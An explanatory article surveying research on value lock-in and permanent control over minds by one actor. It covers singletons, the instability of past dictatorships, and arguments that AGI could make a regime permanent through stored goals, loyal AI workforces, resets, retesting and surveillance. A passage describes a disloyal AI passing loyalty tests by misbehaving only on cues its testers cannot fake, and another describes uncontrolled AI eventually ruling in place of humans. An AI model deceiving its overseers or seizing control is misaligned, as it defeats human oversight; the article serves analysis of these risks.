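# Permanent control over minds by a single actor: the risk of lock-in and the proposed checks

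## What lock-in and control over minds mean

Permanent control over minds is a hypothetical outcome in which one person, company, state or AI system controls the technology that other minds depend on, and nobody can take that control away. This technology, called *cognitive infrastructure*, is the hardware, models, networks and interfaces through which minds think, remember, learn or communicate. For people alive today, it includes phones, search engines and chatbots. A *digital mind* is a mind that runs as software, either an AI system or a computer emulation of a particular person's brain. Its cognitive infrastructure would also include the computer it runs on. Much of the vocabulary comes from philosophers and AI researchers who study the very long-run future, and their central term is *lock-in*.

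A hypothetical case illustrates such control. A woman keeps her diary and contacts in a memory aid that reminds her who people are and what she promised them. She asks an AI adviser about her pension and about a quarrel with her brother. A third program summarises the news each morning, and all three run on one company's model. She would notice at once if the company doubled its price or shut the service down, but she would find it much harder to notice that the memory aid had begun to bring up old grievances more often, that the adviser had started to favour funds the company owns, or that the news summary had dropped a certain kind of story. She has no other record of her past to compare with, and she rarely checks the news elsewhere.

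Few people rely mainly on AI for news yet. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), based on an international survey, found that 10% of respondents used chatbots for news weekly, up from 7% a year earlier, and only 1% called AI their main source. In the 27 markets where the survey asked about checking, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked through to the original story. By their own account, then, roughly half of the users check less often.

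Some experimental evidence suggests that such influence can go unnoticed. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments, led from Cornell University, in which 2,582 people wrote about contested social questions, some of them with autocomplete suggestions slanted to one side. The attitudes those people reported afterwards moved towards the slant, and most of them were unaware of it. Warnings made no difference, as Scientific American’s *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* reported, and even people who accepted none of the suggested text shifted. The survey came directly after the writing task, so it provides little evidence about whether the shift lasted.

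The woman is still far from being under permanent control. She can cancel, buy a newspaper or complain to a regulator, and the company can influence her thinking only through what it tells her.

### Three kinds of control over a mind

Control over what a mind is told works on any mind that learns from outside itself. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs list censorship, disinformation, persuasion, and the algorithms that choose what people see as methods of this control. Such control leaves the mind's own judgement in place, at least at first, though the autocomplete experiments suggest that a steady slant gradually changes attitudes.

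Control over a mind can extend to what it values. The philosopher William MacAskill points out in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) that people today can alter their own preferences only clumsily, by changing their friends or their reading, by meditating, or by taking drugs. A digital mind's beliefs and preferences are stored in its code or numerical parameters, so anyone who could edit those and understood them well enough could set its preferences precisely. He expects that neuroscience could eventually allow something similar for biological brains, and that people will probably be able to choose their children's preferences. A tyrant whose subjects were designed to approve of him would not need the informers and secret police of the twentieth century.

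The remaining kind is control over whether and how a mind runs. A *host*, whoever controls the hardware on which a digital mind runs, has this control in full because it could pause the mind, copy it or restore an earlier version. Biological humans are subject to a cruder form. A jailer can confine, sedate or kill a prisoner, but he cannot return her to an earlier mental state and try a different argument.

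| | What it is told | What it values | Whether and how it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological human | Yes, through media, search and AI assistants | Weakly, through upbringing, persuasion or drugs; perhaps precisely with later neuroscience | Only by physical force |
| Human with a brain interface | Yes, perhaps without passing through the eyes or ears | Possibly, if the device can alter brain activity as well as record it | In part: the supplier could alter or switch off whatever the device does |
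| Digital mind | Yes, potentially every input it has | Yes, given enough understanding of its code or parameters | Yes |

The entries for brain interfaces are an inference from the other two rows, since MacAskill does not discuss such devices. The supplier's control over a person would depend largely on how much of her thinking she had moved onto the device. If the supplier switches off an implant that restores hearing, the user loses only her hearing. Someone who kept most of her memories on a company's servers would be in a position much closer to that of a digital mind.

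### Two definitions of lock-in

Historians of technology use "lock-in" for choices that become hard to reverse once people have built on them. It arises from *path dependence*, the wider tendency for early and sometimes accidental events to determine which of several possible outcomes persists. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios about AI risk, gives the example of Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, with which Parliament settled a dispute between railway interests over track width. Sunk costs, habits and the need to coordinate often keep such a choice in place, whether or not the better technology was chosen.

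Writers on the long-run future have much longer periods in mind. In *Weak point in most important century*, Holden Karnofsky uses "lock-in" to mean that things such as who holds power or which ideologies dominate stay fixed "indefinitely, plausibly for billions of years". He calls the opposite "dynamism", in which these things change over decades, centuries or millennia, as they always have.

In *The precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord describes the loss of humanity's potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures", and he defines lock-in as the point at which key aspects of a civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman quote that definition in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), but they define lock-in in terms of uncertainty instead. In their definition, a feature of the long-run future locks in at a particular time if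 there was notable uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out and much less afterwards, with far fewer outcomes still having a non-trivial probability.

Suppose four forms of world government each have a 25% chance of prevailing in the long run, and ten years later one has a 97% chance and the others 1% each. On this definition, the form of government locked in during that decade, even if nobody has set it up yet. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mean the probabilities that an extremely well-informed observer would assign after watching millions of similar civilisations run their course, while still treating things like the weather as chance.

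They reject Ord's version because "impossible to change" doesn't specify for whom change must be impossible. An AI system built to enforce a constitution and to dislike any amendment could, in one sense, amend the text tomorrow, since nothing stands in its way, but it never will because of how it was made. Whether Ord's definition covers this case depends on what counts as an option for such a system, whereas forecasting whether the constitution will change doesn't require settling that question. MacAskill reaches the same conclusion by considering human rulers, who may shape society a certain way forever because they never want to change course, even though they could. He regards this as one of the central cases, and a definition based on being unable to escape excludes it.

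The uncertainty definition, as its three proponents concede, cannot distinguish a society that rashly freezes somebody's current best guess from one that has thought for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind, though it remains willing to. MacAskill adds that nothing fixes how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a reduction is "significant", so there is no sharp border between lock-in and ordinary path dependence. Ord's wording also captures the complaint of the people living under lock-in, which the uncertainty definition leaves out. Still, the uncertainty definition is better for asking whether control over minds could become permanent, because the controllers may be able to relent but never do so.

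It also allows for a future that is locked in but keeps changing. Formation Research, a group that works on these risks, proposes in *What is lock-in?* to count as lock-in any feature that stays constant, within some margin, over a long interval, and gives the Great Wall of China as an example. MacAskill's counterexample is a contest between the United States and China for supremacy after superintelligent AI arrives. The winner's system of government might change many times afterwards, but the outcome of the contest would still have settled much about where things end up.

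*AGI and Lock-in* uses the term *global value lock-in* for a situation in which powerful actors could at first have adopted many different values, but after some date they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely ever to adopt values outside it. The term still applies if the situation eventually ends, provided that it lasts millions of years and matters a great deal during that time.

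### Singletons and multipolar worlds

None of these definitions mentions a ruler. The usual source for the idea of a single agency in charge is Bostrom (2005). *What is a Singleton?* uses "singleton", a term from set theory, for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory. A world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

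Many kinds of arrangement would count as a singleton. The philosopher Nick Bostrom names a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, and a human mind uploaded to a computer and enhanced until it dominates the world. Some singletons would have no ruler. If every advanced culture came to hold the same basic values, the cultures and their shared values would together count as the single decision-making agency. A moral code that told its followers to favour one another would also count, once it had enough followers that everyone else would gain by joining them. A singleton could contain as much disagreement as a liberal democracy does, and a superintelligent one might enforce a few background rules so quietly that its inhabitants hardly noticed it.

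In a *multipolar world*, by contrast, several actors hold enough power that none can dictate to the rest. The woman with the memory aid might then switch to a supplier in another country, and her government might learn from better-run neighbours.

Whether a world has a singleton and whether it is locked in are separate questions, so a multipolar world is not necessarily safe. A world republic whose voters regularly turn out the government is a singleton with much of its future undecided. *What is lock-in?* reports Riedel's view that an AI singleton locks in its values if those values are stable. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also count it as a lock-in event if many independent groups sent settlers into space in different directions and so made global coordination permanently impossible. MacAskill describes a future in which defending a star system is so much easier than conquering one that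 whoever first holds it keeps it. No one rules that whole world, but every local ruler might permanently control the minds in their own territory. A balance of power between states protects people from a world ruler, but it gives the subjects of any one state less protection from their own ruler unless they can leave or outsiders can intervene.

### From monopoly to dominance to lock-in

Suppose the woman's supplier drives out all its competitors and becomes a monopolist. A legislature can still regulate the company, a court can break it up, and she can go back to paper. Stead and Hobbs, adapting a definition from the sociologist Max Weber, define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including when others resist. By that definition, the company has power over its customers but little over the state.

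To become dominant, the company would also have to overcome the state's resistance. Ministries, armies and industries would have to rely on its systems so heavily that they could not refuse its terms. Stead and Hobbs describe this route, in which an actor that controls indispensable AI infrastructure can dictate terms and resist regulation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that ordinary people would lose political influence to the owners of AI as their work lost its economic value. Dependence alone is probably not enough, because a government that needs a data centre can send soldiers to take it over. The company would therefore also need a way to resist force, whether weapons of its own or the loyalty of the people and machines that the government would send. States and armies already have the means to use force, so they could become dominant without first becoming monopolists.

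The extreme case is usually called a *decisive strategic advantage*, a position of superiority sufficient for complete world domination. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that what counts as sufficient depends on circumstances, since a technology that would have allowed world domination in the year 1000 might not be enough today. So dominance can end when others catch up. It can also end with a death, a mutiny or a change of heart. Hitler's intended "Thousand-Year Reich", an example cited in *AGI and Lock-in*, lasted twelve years and fell to outside armies.

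To turn dominance into lock-in, an actor has to close off those exits. It must keep rivals from arising, keep its direction when its leaders die or are replaced, and stop its own goals from shifting over time (*value drift*). It must also stop depending on people who might refuse to cooperate. Stead and Hobbs observe that heads of state have always needed generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might turn on them, and that populations have had bargaining power because rulers needed their labour and military service. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), argue that loyal automated armies and bureaucracies would let leaders rely on far fewer supporters and then hold on to the same values. Whether technology could meet all these conditions is a separate question. The ruler must also want lock-in, and MacAskill allows that a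 world dictator might later give up power.

An actor need not meet every condition on the first day. MacAskill uses the term *lock-in escape velocity* for the alternative, in which a government that can secure itself for 10 years uses them to secure the next 20, and those to secure 40 more. On this account, there may be no single date on which dominance turns into lock-in. An example with invented odds shows why doubling the periods matters. If a regime has a 95% chance of surviving each period and must renew its hold every ten years, it has less than a 1% chance of lasting a thousand years. If each period is instead twice as long as the one before, starting from ten years, seventeen periods add up to more than a million years, and the regime has about a 42% chance of surviving them all. These results depend on the assumed 95%, and no regime has yet shown that its odds stay that high as the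 periods lengthen.

### Lock-in that people might want

Permanence is not always a threat. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that people might want to secure some basic human rights for a very long time, and that some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from ever locking in. MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox in *What We Owe the Future*. *What is lock-in?* proposes a rule against ever banning criticism, so that every other rule stays open to challenge.

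Each generation may be wrong about some of the things it is certain of. A society that had made slavery permanent would have thought itself wise, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that AI systems could entrench the defects of present values in the same way. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose an institution that resists all change except from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection, so that values could still change through a fixed procedure. The economist Robin Hanson, reviewing MacAskill's book in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, doubts that this is safe. He argues that a central power strong enough to limit competition between values and protect a long period of reflection would also be strong enough to freeze values itself.

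## The theoretical argument that control could become permanent

A central power that wanted to freeze values would have to survive the threats that brought down earlier regimes. Some writers argue that it could, because machines able to do all human work would remove most of those threats. Nobody has built such machines, so the argument relies on history for the causes of past collapses and on reasoning for the claim that technology could remove them.

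### Why past regimes ended

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman sort the causes of instability into foreign intervention, ageing and death, technological or social change, and internal rebellion. Spanish conquistadors and their native allies destroyed the Aztec empire about a century after it was founded. Outsiders can also unsettle a state without invading it. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns during its long isolation, and took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. New technology can shift values as well as power. Farming let large groups live close together, which favoured hierarchy over equality, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. A rebellion can succeed because soldiers and police join it or let it happen, or because the rebels are strong enough to beat the forces that stay loyal.

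Karnofsky's list in *Weak point in most important century* overlaps with this one but adds natural events, such as a change in climate, and every government's limited ability to see what its subjects are doing. He also observes that most modern governments don't try to keep things as they are, because they answer to large populations whose lives they are meant to improve.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that the instability of past states is weak evidence about a future without the four causes they identify. They don't claim that these are the only causes. A world government, for example, would have no foreign enemies. Such a government has been technologically possible only for a short time, so its absence so far is weak evidence about whether one will ever exist.

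### Succession after Stalin and Mao

The economist Bryan Caplan examines totalitarian regimes in "The totalitarian threat", his chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). By totalitarian he means a government that tries to remake human nature, with an all-embracing ideology, a single party, police terror, and control of the economy, the army and the means of communication. The main totalitarian regimes were short-lived, although ordinary authoritarian governments have often lasted a long time. Caplan asks whether the totalitarian regimes were bound to fail or were merely unlucky.

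Caplan has few cases to work with, and he counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as roughly one. Nazi Germany fell only to foreign armies. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home once he was dictator, and his generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy, so Caplan thinks he could have ruled for life if he had started fewer wars. Stalin and Mao did rule for life, and their systems softened only after they died. Khrushchev, who won the struggle to succeed Stalin, kept the basic structure but killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. His colleagues later removed him and stopped public discussion of the party's "mistakes". As the leadership aged, it ran short of reliable veterans of the Stalin years, and in 1985 it appointed the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms got out of control. China changed faster. Mao died in 1976, and after a brief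 power struggle Deng Xiaoping in effect returned farming to private hands and moved towards free markets, though the country remained a dictatorship.

Caplan argues that these two systems changed because new leaders became unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain them. He rejects the explanation that they changed because they didn't work, since both were most secure while their leaders were starving millions of people, and the reforms began when conditions were comparatively good. The new leaders could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and the highest officials saw it best because they travelled. A regime can cut itself off, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, but it then stops learning from the rest of the world and may fall so far behind that its neighbours can remove it at little risk.

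This dilemma disappears if no freer countries remain. A totalitarian world government could stagnate without falling behind anybody, and potential successors would have no evidence that a better life was possible. Caplan thinks a world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's *1984*, would be almost as stable.

Joseph Torigian's *A Hard Act to Follow* (2023) disputes the usual account of how Khrushchev and Deng won power. Both transitions brought in more reform-minded leaders, but if neither man won because of his policies, a hard-liner might have won instead. That would fit Caplan's view that luck helped to end these regimes, but it would suggest that richer neighbours had less influence.

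Caplan expects better surveillance to make little difference, because the Soviet Union after Stalin already kept people afraid by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. The danger to the system came from party members who hid their doubts until they reached the top. He therefore worries more about brain scans or genetic tests that could screen such people out, drugs that make people docile, and medicine that keeps the leader alive. He thinks Stalin and Mao would still be in power if medicine had been good enough.

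### How long a dictator who never aged would last

Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, tried to measure the effect of ageing on dictators. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite his estimate, unpublished at the time, that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if ageing were eliminated.

Sandberg explained the method in a podcast interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours. He took databases of political leaders and used a statistical method called a Cox proportional hazards model to estimate how much factors such as age raise the yearly risk of losing power. The average reign in his data was about 12 years or somewhat more. A new dictator runs a high risk because he has many enemies. The risk drops as he gets rid of them and then climbs slowly, partly because he is getting older. Relatively few dictators die at home in bed, and most lose power to ambitious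 people in their own circle.

Jacob Nyrup of the University of Oslo finds that the average age of dictators rose from 55 to 65 after 1950, while that of democratic leaders stayed at around 55. One explanation he examines is better medicine, but another is that dictators have become better at avoiding removal, so the ages alone don't show how much of the rise is due to longer lives.

Sandberg and Caplan could both be right. Sandberg's figure is an average over all sorts of dictators, whereas Caplan is concerned with the few who had already made themselves safe from their colleagues. Sandberg also measures how long one person rules, while the outcome in the Soviet case depended on what the next ruler did. The four-year figure may also mislead because ending ageing would lengthen a reign much more for a dictator whose generals cannot turn on him than for one whose generals are likely to kill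 him. A rough calculation shows this, using a simpler model than Sandberg's in which a dictator faces the same risk every year. An average reign of 12 years then corresponds to a yearly risk of about 8.3%, and one of 16 years to about 6.3%, so ageing accounts for roughly two percentage points. If a ruler could remove every risk except ageing, the average reign would be 48 years. If he could remove ageing as well, it would have no limit.

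### Storing a ruler's goals

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that technology could also deal with the generals. They assume *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They begin with the problem of passing on what an institution's founders wanted.

Written documents are a poor way to preserve an institution's goals. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think about a technology invented since, and they didn't write down enough for anyone to work it out. A stored mind could answer such questions. If brain emulation becomes possible, an institution could store its founders' minds. Otherwise it could keep an AI system that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with them. Whenever a new dilemma came up, the institution would run the stored mind, explain the case and ask for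 a ruling. The goal could be almost anything, including reverence for a particular religion, a ban on certain weapons or a rule that all decisions be democratic.

Stored data can decay, and the basic remedy is to keep several copies and go with the majority. Suppose, for illustration, that each copy has a 1% chance of being wrong. With three copies, the majority is wrong if at least two copies are wrong. The chance of exactly two wrong copies is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 and the chance of three is 0.01³, for a total of about 0.03%. With five copies, the majority is wrong about 0.001% of the time, and each further pair of copies cuts the failure rate roughly thirtyfold.

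Over very long periods, even a 0.001% chance of failure is too high. If the institution repaired its copies once a year and the 1% applied to each year, a set of five would almost certainly fail at some point in a million years. With nine copies, the chance of a failure would be about 1.2%. Protection against random errors therefore grows much faster than the number of copies, which is why Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that storage is the easy part. Real error-correcting codes do better than plain copying. The noisy-channel coding theorem, a result in information theory, implies that for long messages a fixed multiple of the original storage is enough to make the chance of error as small as one likes. Protecting calculations takes somewhat more resources. An institution could protect a calculation of *w* steps by repeating steps on separate hardware, which would take about *w* log *w*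 steps and is feasible even when *w* is enormous.

All this requires the errors to be independent. A meteor that hits a computer, for example, destroys every copy inside it. If a common cause has a 0.1% chance of corrupting all the copies at once, three copies fail about 0.13% of the time, five fail about 0.10%, and no number of copies gets below 0.1%. The institution can deal with earthquakes and fires by keeping copies on different continents and replacing any it loses. But distance doesn't protect against a flaw in the design of the stored mind, because every copy contains it.

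Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy all the copies. *AGI and Lock-in* cites Toby Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a one in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or a collapse without recovery. A civilisation of machines would probably be safer still, because asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by filling the sky with dust, which kills plants and whatever eats them. Machines could run on nuclear power until the sky cleared.

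Formation Research, in a post on digital error correction, accepts this part of the argument and contrasts a digital ruler with North Korea's leaders. The regime there tried to preserve its ideology from one leader to the next, but the leaders differed in personality, health and competence. A digital ruler would not change in these ways. The comparison explains why a digital ruler might be steadier, but it doesn't test the claim, because no computer has governed a country.

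### Replacing the people a ruler needs

A stored goal has no effect until somebody acts on it, and rulers have always had to rely on people with wishes of their own. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose that AI systems *aligned* with the institution's goal do every job on which its survival depends. Such systems would be at least as good at pursuing the goal as a very capable and highly motivated person. They would still make mistakes, and an army of them could lose a battle, but they would never deliberately try to bring the institution down, for example by staging a coup.

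Emulations of one loyal person are an obvious candidate for these jobs. However, people care about their own happiness, so a thousand copies of the same person might start to compete with each other. The paper predicts that systems designed for the purpose would be more reliable. Developers could test them in many simulated emergencies and might be able to read their thoughts directly.

No one yet knows how to build an AI system that dependably has the goals its makers intend, and many researchers think this *alignment problem* could be very hard. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that lock-in requires solving only an easier version of it. Human-level systems would be enough, so nobody would have to control a superintelligence. A dominant institution could also forbid competing systems, which would let it use slow ones and spend years studying each. The systems' values wouldn't have to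 match the founder's exactly either, though what became permanent would then only approximate what the founder wanted. A ruler might well prefer an AI successor that mostly agrees with him to a long line of human heirs, because the AI would never have to hand over power again.

The authors think that people would probably solve this easier problem given enough time and investment, but they don't guarantee that there will be enough time before AGI is widely used.

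### Goals that change through learning

Error correction ensures that a computer runs a program exactly as written, but it doesn't prevent that program from developing different goals. A mind that acts in the world has to keep learning. In humans, values seem to be mixed up with habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, so new experience can change them. If AI systems are similar, some of what they learn will change their values too. A goal may also change because the ideas in it change. For example, a system told to preserve democracy will act differently if it comes to understand "democracy" differently.

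Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest several ways to limit such drift:

- **Resets.** The institution regularly returns its systems to an earlier state that it has tested, and for an important decision it starts a fresh copy of the original mind, which has had no time to drift.
- **Supervision.** A system that must study a subject for years works under copies that study it much less and have to approve each result.
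- **Retesting.** Other systems put each one through simulated crises to see whether it is still loyal.
- **Votes.** Many copies hear the evidence in different orders, judge separately and follow the majority.

Some of these would be terrible to do to a mind that can suffer, but a ruler who didn't care might do them anyway.

A disloyal system could pass every test by misbehaving only when it sees something its testers can't fake, such as the factors of a number too large for anyone to factorise. The paper suggests supervising a system closely whenever anything so unprecedented appears, and examining its internal computations for signs of disloyalty. It considers it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for sufficiently transparent AI could eventually build it, but with considerable uncertainty.

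Voting also has a limit, the one that matters most for learning. It removes random drift, but if an argument tends to pull every copy the same way, voting makes the change more likely. Sandberg told a Future of Life Institute podcast that error-prone processes can be combined into a far more reliable one, provided that their error rate is below a certain threshold. For a simple majority vote, that threshold is 50%. Suppose, again with an invented number, that a clever argument has a 60% chance of changing the values of any copy that hears it. Its chance of changing a majority is then 65% among three copies and 68% among five, and keeps rising with the size of the group.

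If some idea regularly turned the institution's systems against their original values, the institution could train simpler systems to recognise the idea and keep it away from everyone else. In the extreme case, it could stop all philosophy, and then all technological progress, so that no new situation ever arose. Caplan reached a similar conclusion about human totalitarian states, which would find a rule against all change easier to follow than a rule against dangerous change. In both cases, stopping change works only if no rival is still advancing.

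Overall, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but say they cannot list every possible source of drift and rule each one out. They are least sure about the parts of the argument on alignment and drift, and describe the parts on storing information and resisting outside disruption as solid.

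### Suppressing rivals

The argument that an institution could resist disruption assumes that it already has uncontested military and economic dominance, and leaves aside how it gained that dominance. Such an institution wouldn't need its subjects' cooperation. Machines would produce its energy, run its offices and command its forces, so a strike could do it no serious harm. Subjects could threaten it only by taking some action, which it could watch for.

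At most, a single actor in control might assign one AI system to watch each person all the time. *AGI and Lock-in* gives a 2022 price of about $10 an hour for renting hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain, or more. At that price, watching one person would cost about $88,000 a year, which is far too much for a whole population. But the price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade, and a hundredfold fall would bring the annual cost per person below $900. *AGI and Lock-in* also predicts that AGI would make the world much richer, making the cost easier to bear.

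They doubt that so much surveillance would be necessary. The institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power, and from leaving for parts of space outside its control. It might tolerate open criticism, since critics could not win over its AI systems. But an institution whose AI systems stay loyal only if certain ideas never reach them would have to censor everyone.

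Two of the dangers the paper mentions look more serious. A less capable AI system might not understand what a more capable one was doing, so the institution would have to keep its own AI at the frontier or ban anything better. The paper also leaves open whether computer security would hold. If one organisation runs the whole world on similar systems, here too they would share flaws. An attacker could search for those flaws, and a single attack might spread everywhere, which it could not do in a more varied world.

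How long such an institution could last depends partly on whether it stays on Earth. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are especially confident that one could last millions of years on Earth, because it could do so through complete stagnation. To last for billions or trillions of years, it would have to escape the ageing sun, which takes technological progress, and it might meet alien civilisations with comparable power. Setting aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, and they give a probability of at least 20% that this is feasible. These estimates concern what somebody could build and give little indication of whether anybody will build it.

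### The odds of entering and of escaping

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also give a reason to expect lock-in sooner or later. If the world has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will almost certainly enter one over a long enough time. For example, if the chance were 0.1% a year, a figure chosen here only for illustration, the probability of lock-in would be about 63% within a thousand years (1 − 0.999^1000) and over 99.99% within ten thousand.

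This assumes that the world never escapes control. Let *p* be the yearly chance of entering control and *r* the yearly chance of escaping it. In the long run entries and escapes balance, so the world spends a share *p*/(*p* + *r*) of its time under control. The table shows this share for different values of *r* and two values of *p*.

| Yearly chance of escape (*r*) | Average length of control | Share of time under control if *p* is 0.1% | Share if *p* is 0.005% |
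|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 9% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 50% | 5% |
| 0.001% | 100,000 years | 99% | 83% |
| 0.0001% | 1 million years | 99.9% | 98% |

The lower value of *p* comes loosely from Caplan. He puts a 5% probability on a totalitarian world government emerging in the next thousand years and lasting for at least another thousand, which works out at about 0.005% a year. He acknowledges that this involves guesswork. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall in that time, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. With cheap and accurate genetic screening for personality, his estimate is 3% if parents are free to decide how to use it and 10% if governments regulate it extensively.

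In the formula, *p* and *r* count equally, but people disagree far more about *r*. The Nazis held power for 12 years and the Soviet Communist Party for 74, which suggests a yearly chance of escape between about 1% and 8%. At 1%, control lasts an average of a century, and the formula describes a world that sometimes falls under a tyranny and recovers. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman believe that AGI could reduce the yearly chance of escape to one in a million or less. If so, we should expect the world to end up under permanent control for almost any value of *p* that stays above zero, which the historical rates don't imply. In the bottom row of the table, replacing the invented *p* with Caplan's, which is twenty times smaller, hardly changes the result.

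However, *p* may not stay fixed. Suppose it starts at 0.1% and halves every century because people build better safeguards. The chance of ever entering lock-in is then about 18%. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would reply that a world where all such states are permanently unlikely is itself stable in at least one respect. That seems right, but most people would want that kind of stability.

The value of *r* could also change over time. It would keep falling for a regime that reached MacAskill's lock-in escape velocity, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman add that such a regime could wait to decide exactly what to make permanent. Repeated attempts would make lasting lock-in more likely. In the earlier example, which used invented odds, a regime of this kind had about a 42% chance of lasting more than a million years. If five regimes in turn had that chance, the probability that at least one lasted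 that long would be 93%. Karnofsky describes the same imbalance when he says that free societies get ever more chances to choose lock-in, whereas a few years under a government that wants it could be enough.

A year may also be the wrong unit for measuring the risk of lock-in, because the risk may depend on how much changes rather than how much time passes. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could produce a century of technological progress within a decade, while people and institutions would still think and decide at their old speed. If the risk does depend on the amount of change, it could reach the 63% in the first calculation after a hundred years at that pace instead of a thousand.

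Formation Research has looked for ways to raise *r* against a digital ruler of roughly human ability. One is to add random noise to the system's parameters while it runs, so that its control falters and others get a chance to challenge it. Others are to build in a regular restart or a limited lifespan. Noise would probably make the system worse at everything else it does, and a restart helps only if the system cannot rewrite its own design, as the group acknowledges. A more basic difficulty is that someone would have to install these weaknesses before the system took control, and a ruler who wanted to last would look for them and remove them.

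### Competition between societies

According to Karnofsky, Robin Hanson's criticism is that a government might control everything within its borders and still face attack by another government. Karnofsky agrees that technology seems less likely to remove this source of change than any other on his list.

He gives several reasons why it might disappear anyway. With a lead of a few months, whoever first automates scientific research could gain the equivalent of several centuries of progress and then take over. The great powers might foresee this and divide up the galaxy by treaty. Settlements in space might also be easy to defend, as in MacAskill's scenario. None of these is certain. In 2008, Caplan thought it highly implausible that whoever made a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology could keep it to themselves long enough to reorder world politics. A treaty would last only as long as the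 signatories could enforce it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest, however, that rivals could jointly design AI systems to enforce a compromise and give those systems the weapons to do it.

Competition might also lead to lock-in. In Hanson's vision, according to Karnofsky, populations grow until everyone must work almost constantly to survive, so the most productive and hardest-working beings take over. No ruler decides this, and no single actor controls anybody's mind, but the long-run result is fairly predictable, so it would count as lock-in under the uncertainty definition. Hanson's objection is therefore stronger against permanent control by one actor than against lock-in in general.

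Karnofsky calls his original discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and lists it among the weakest points of his argument that this could be the most important century in history. He thinks most of that argument would hold without lock-in, because a change from a world run by humans to one run by something else would matter even if its results weren't permanent. For technical support he relied on informal notes by Jess Riedel, who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, so that work, though far more detailed, does not independently confirm his view. Few others have studied the question closely. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports no known researcher who focuses entirely on the problem.

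### If alignment fails, or AGI never comes

The most serious gap in the argument, as it applies to a human ruler, is probably the unsolved alignment problem. A dictator who cannot trust his AI systems has the same problem as one who cannot trust his generals, except that the systems may be more capable than he is. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that the world would probably not stay as it is if alignment remained unsolved. If people kept building increasingly capable systems that they couldn't control, those systems would eventually rule instead of humans.

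That reply answers people who hope that failed alignment would keep them safe, but it doesn't show that the machines' rule would be stable. The proposed measures against drift rely on an institution whose members start out loyal to one goal, and systems that had escaped human control might have many different goals and fight over them. Humans could permanently lose control even while power among the machines remained unsettled.

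The argument is conditional on AGI, so someone who doubts that AGI will ever exist can accept every step and still see no danger. Its proponents think that a weaker technology might be enough, such as AI that falls well short of human ability in some areas, but they don't work out that case in detail. Caplan's argument doesn't depend on AGI. He argues that a world government, a way to screen out doubters and a long-lived leader would be enough. His argument covers much shorter periods, though, and he offers no reason to think that a human regime could last a million years.

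Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also concede that all minds that think hard enough about ethics may end up with similar values. If so, an institution could not hold on to just any goal while also allowing free inquiry, and a ruler with unusual aims would have to forbid his own machines some kinds of thinking. This would make some lock-ins harder to maintain but would not prevent them.

Finally, the three authors allow that almost nobody might choose to build an institution that they themselves could never change, but they describe how people could end up with one for ordinary reasons. If AGI made wars and changes of power come much faster, leaders might need unusually stable institutions just to stay alive and in office for a normal lifetime. Those leaders would then already have much of what lock-in requires, such as central enforcement of agreements and constant checks on the AI systems that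 run the government. Making the arrangement last a thousand times longer might take little more effort.

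## Minds that run on another party's hardware

*AGI and Lock-in* suggests keeping AI systems loyal by resetting them, retesting them and having copies vote. These methods all require control of the computers the systems run on. Whoever controls the computer running an emulated person could use the same methods on that person. Nobody has emulated a human brain, so the argument about emulated people is still theoretical. But AI developers already routinely copy, reset and edit their systems, and philosophers disagree about whether those systems have any moral status.

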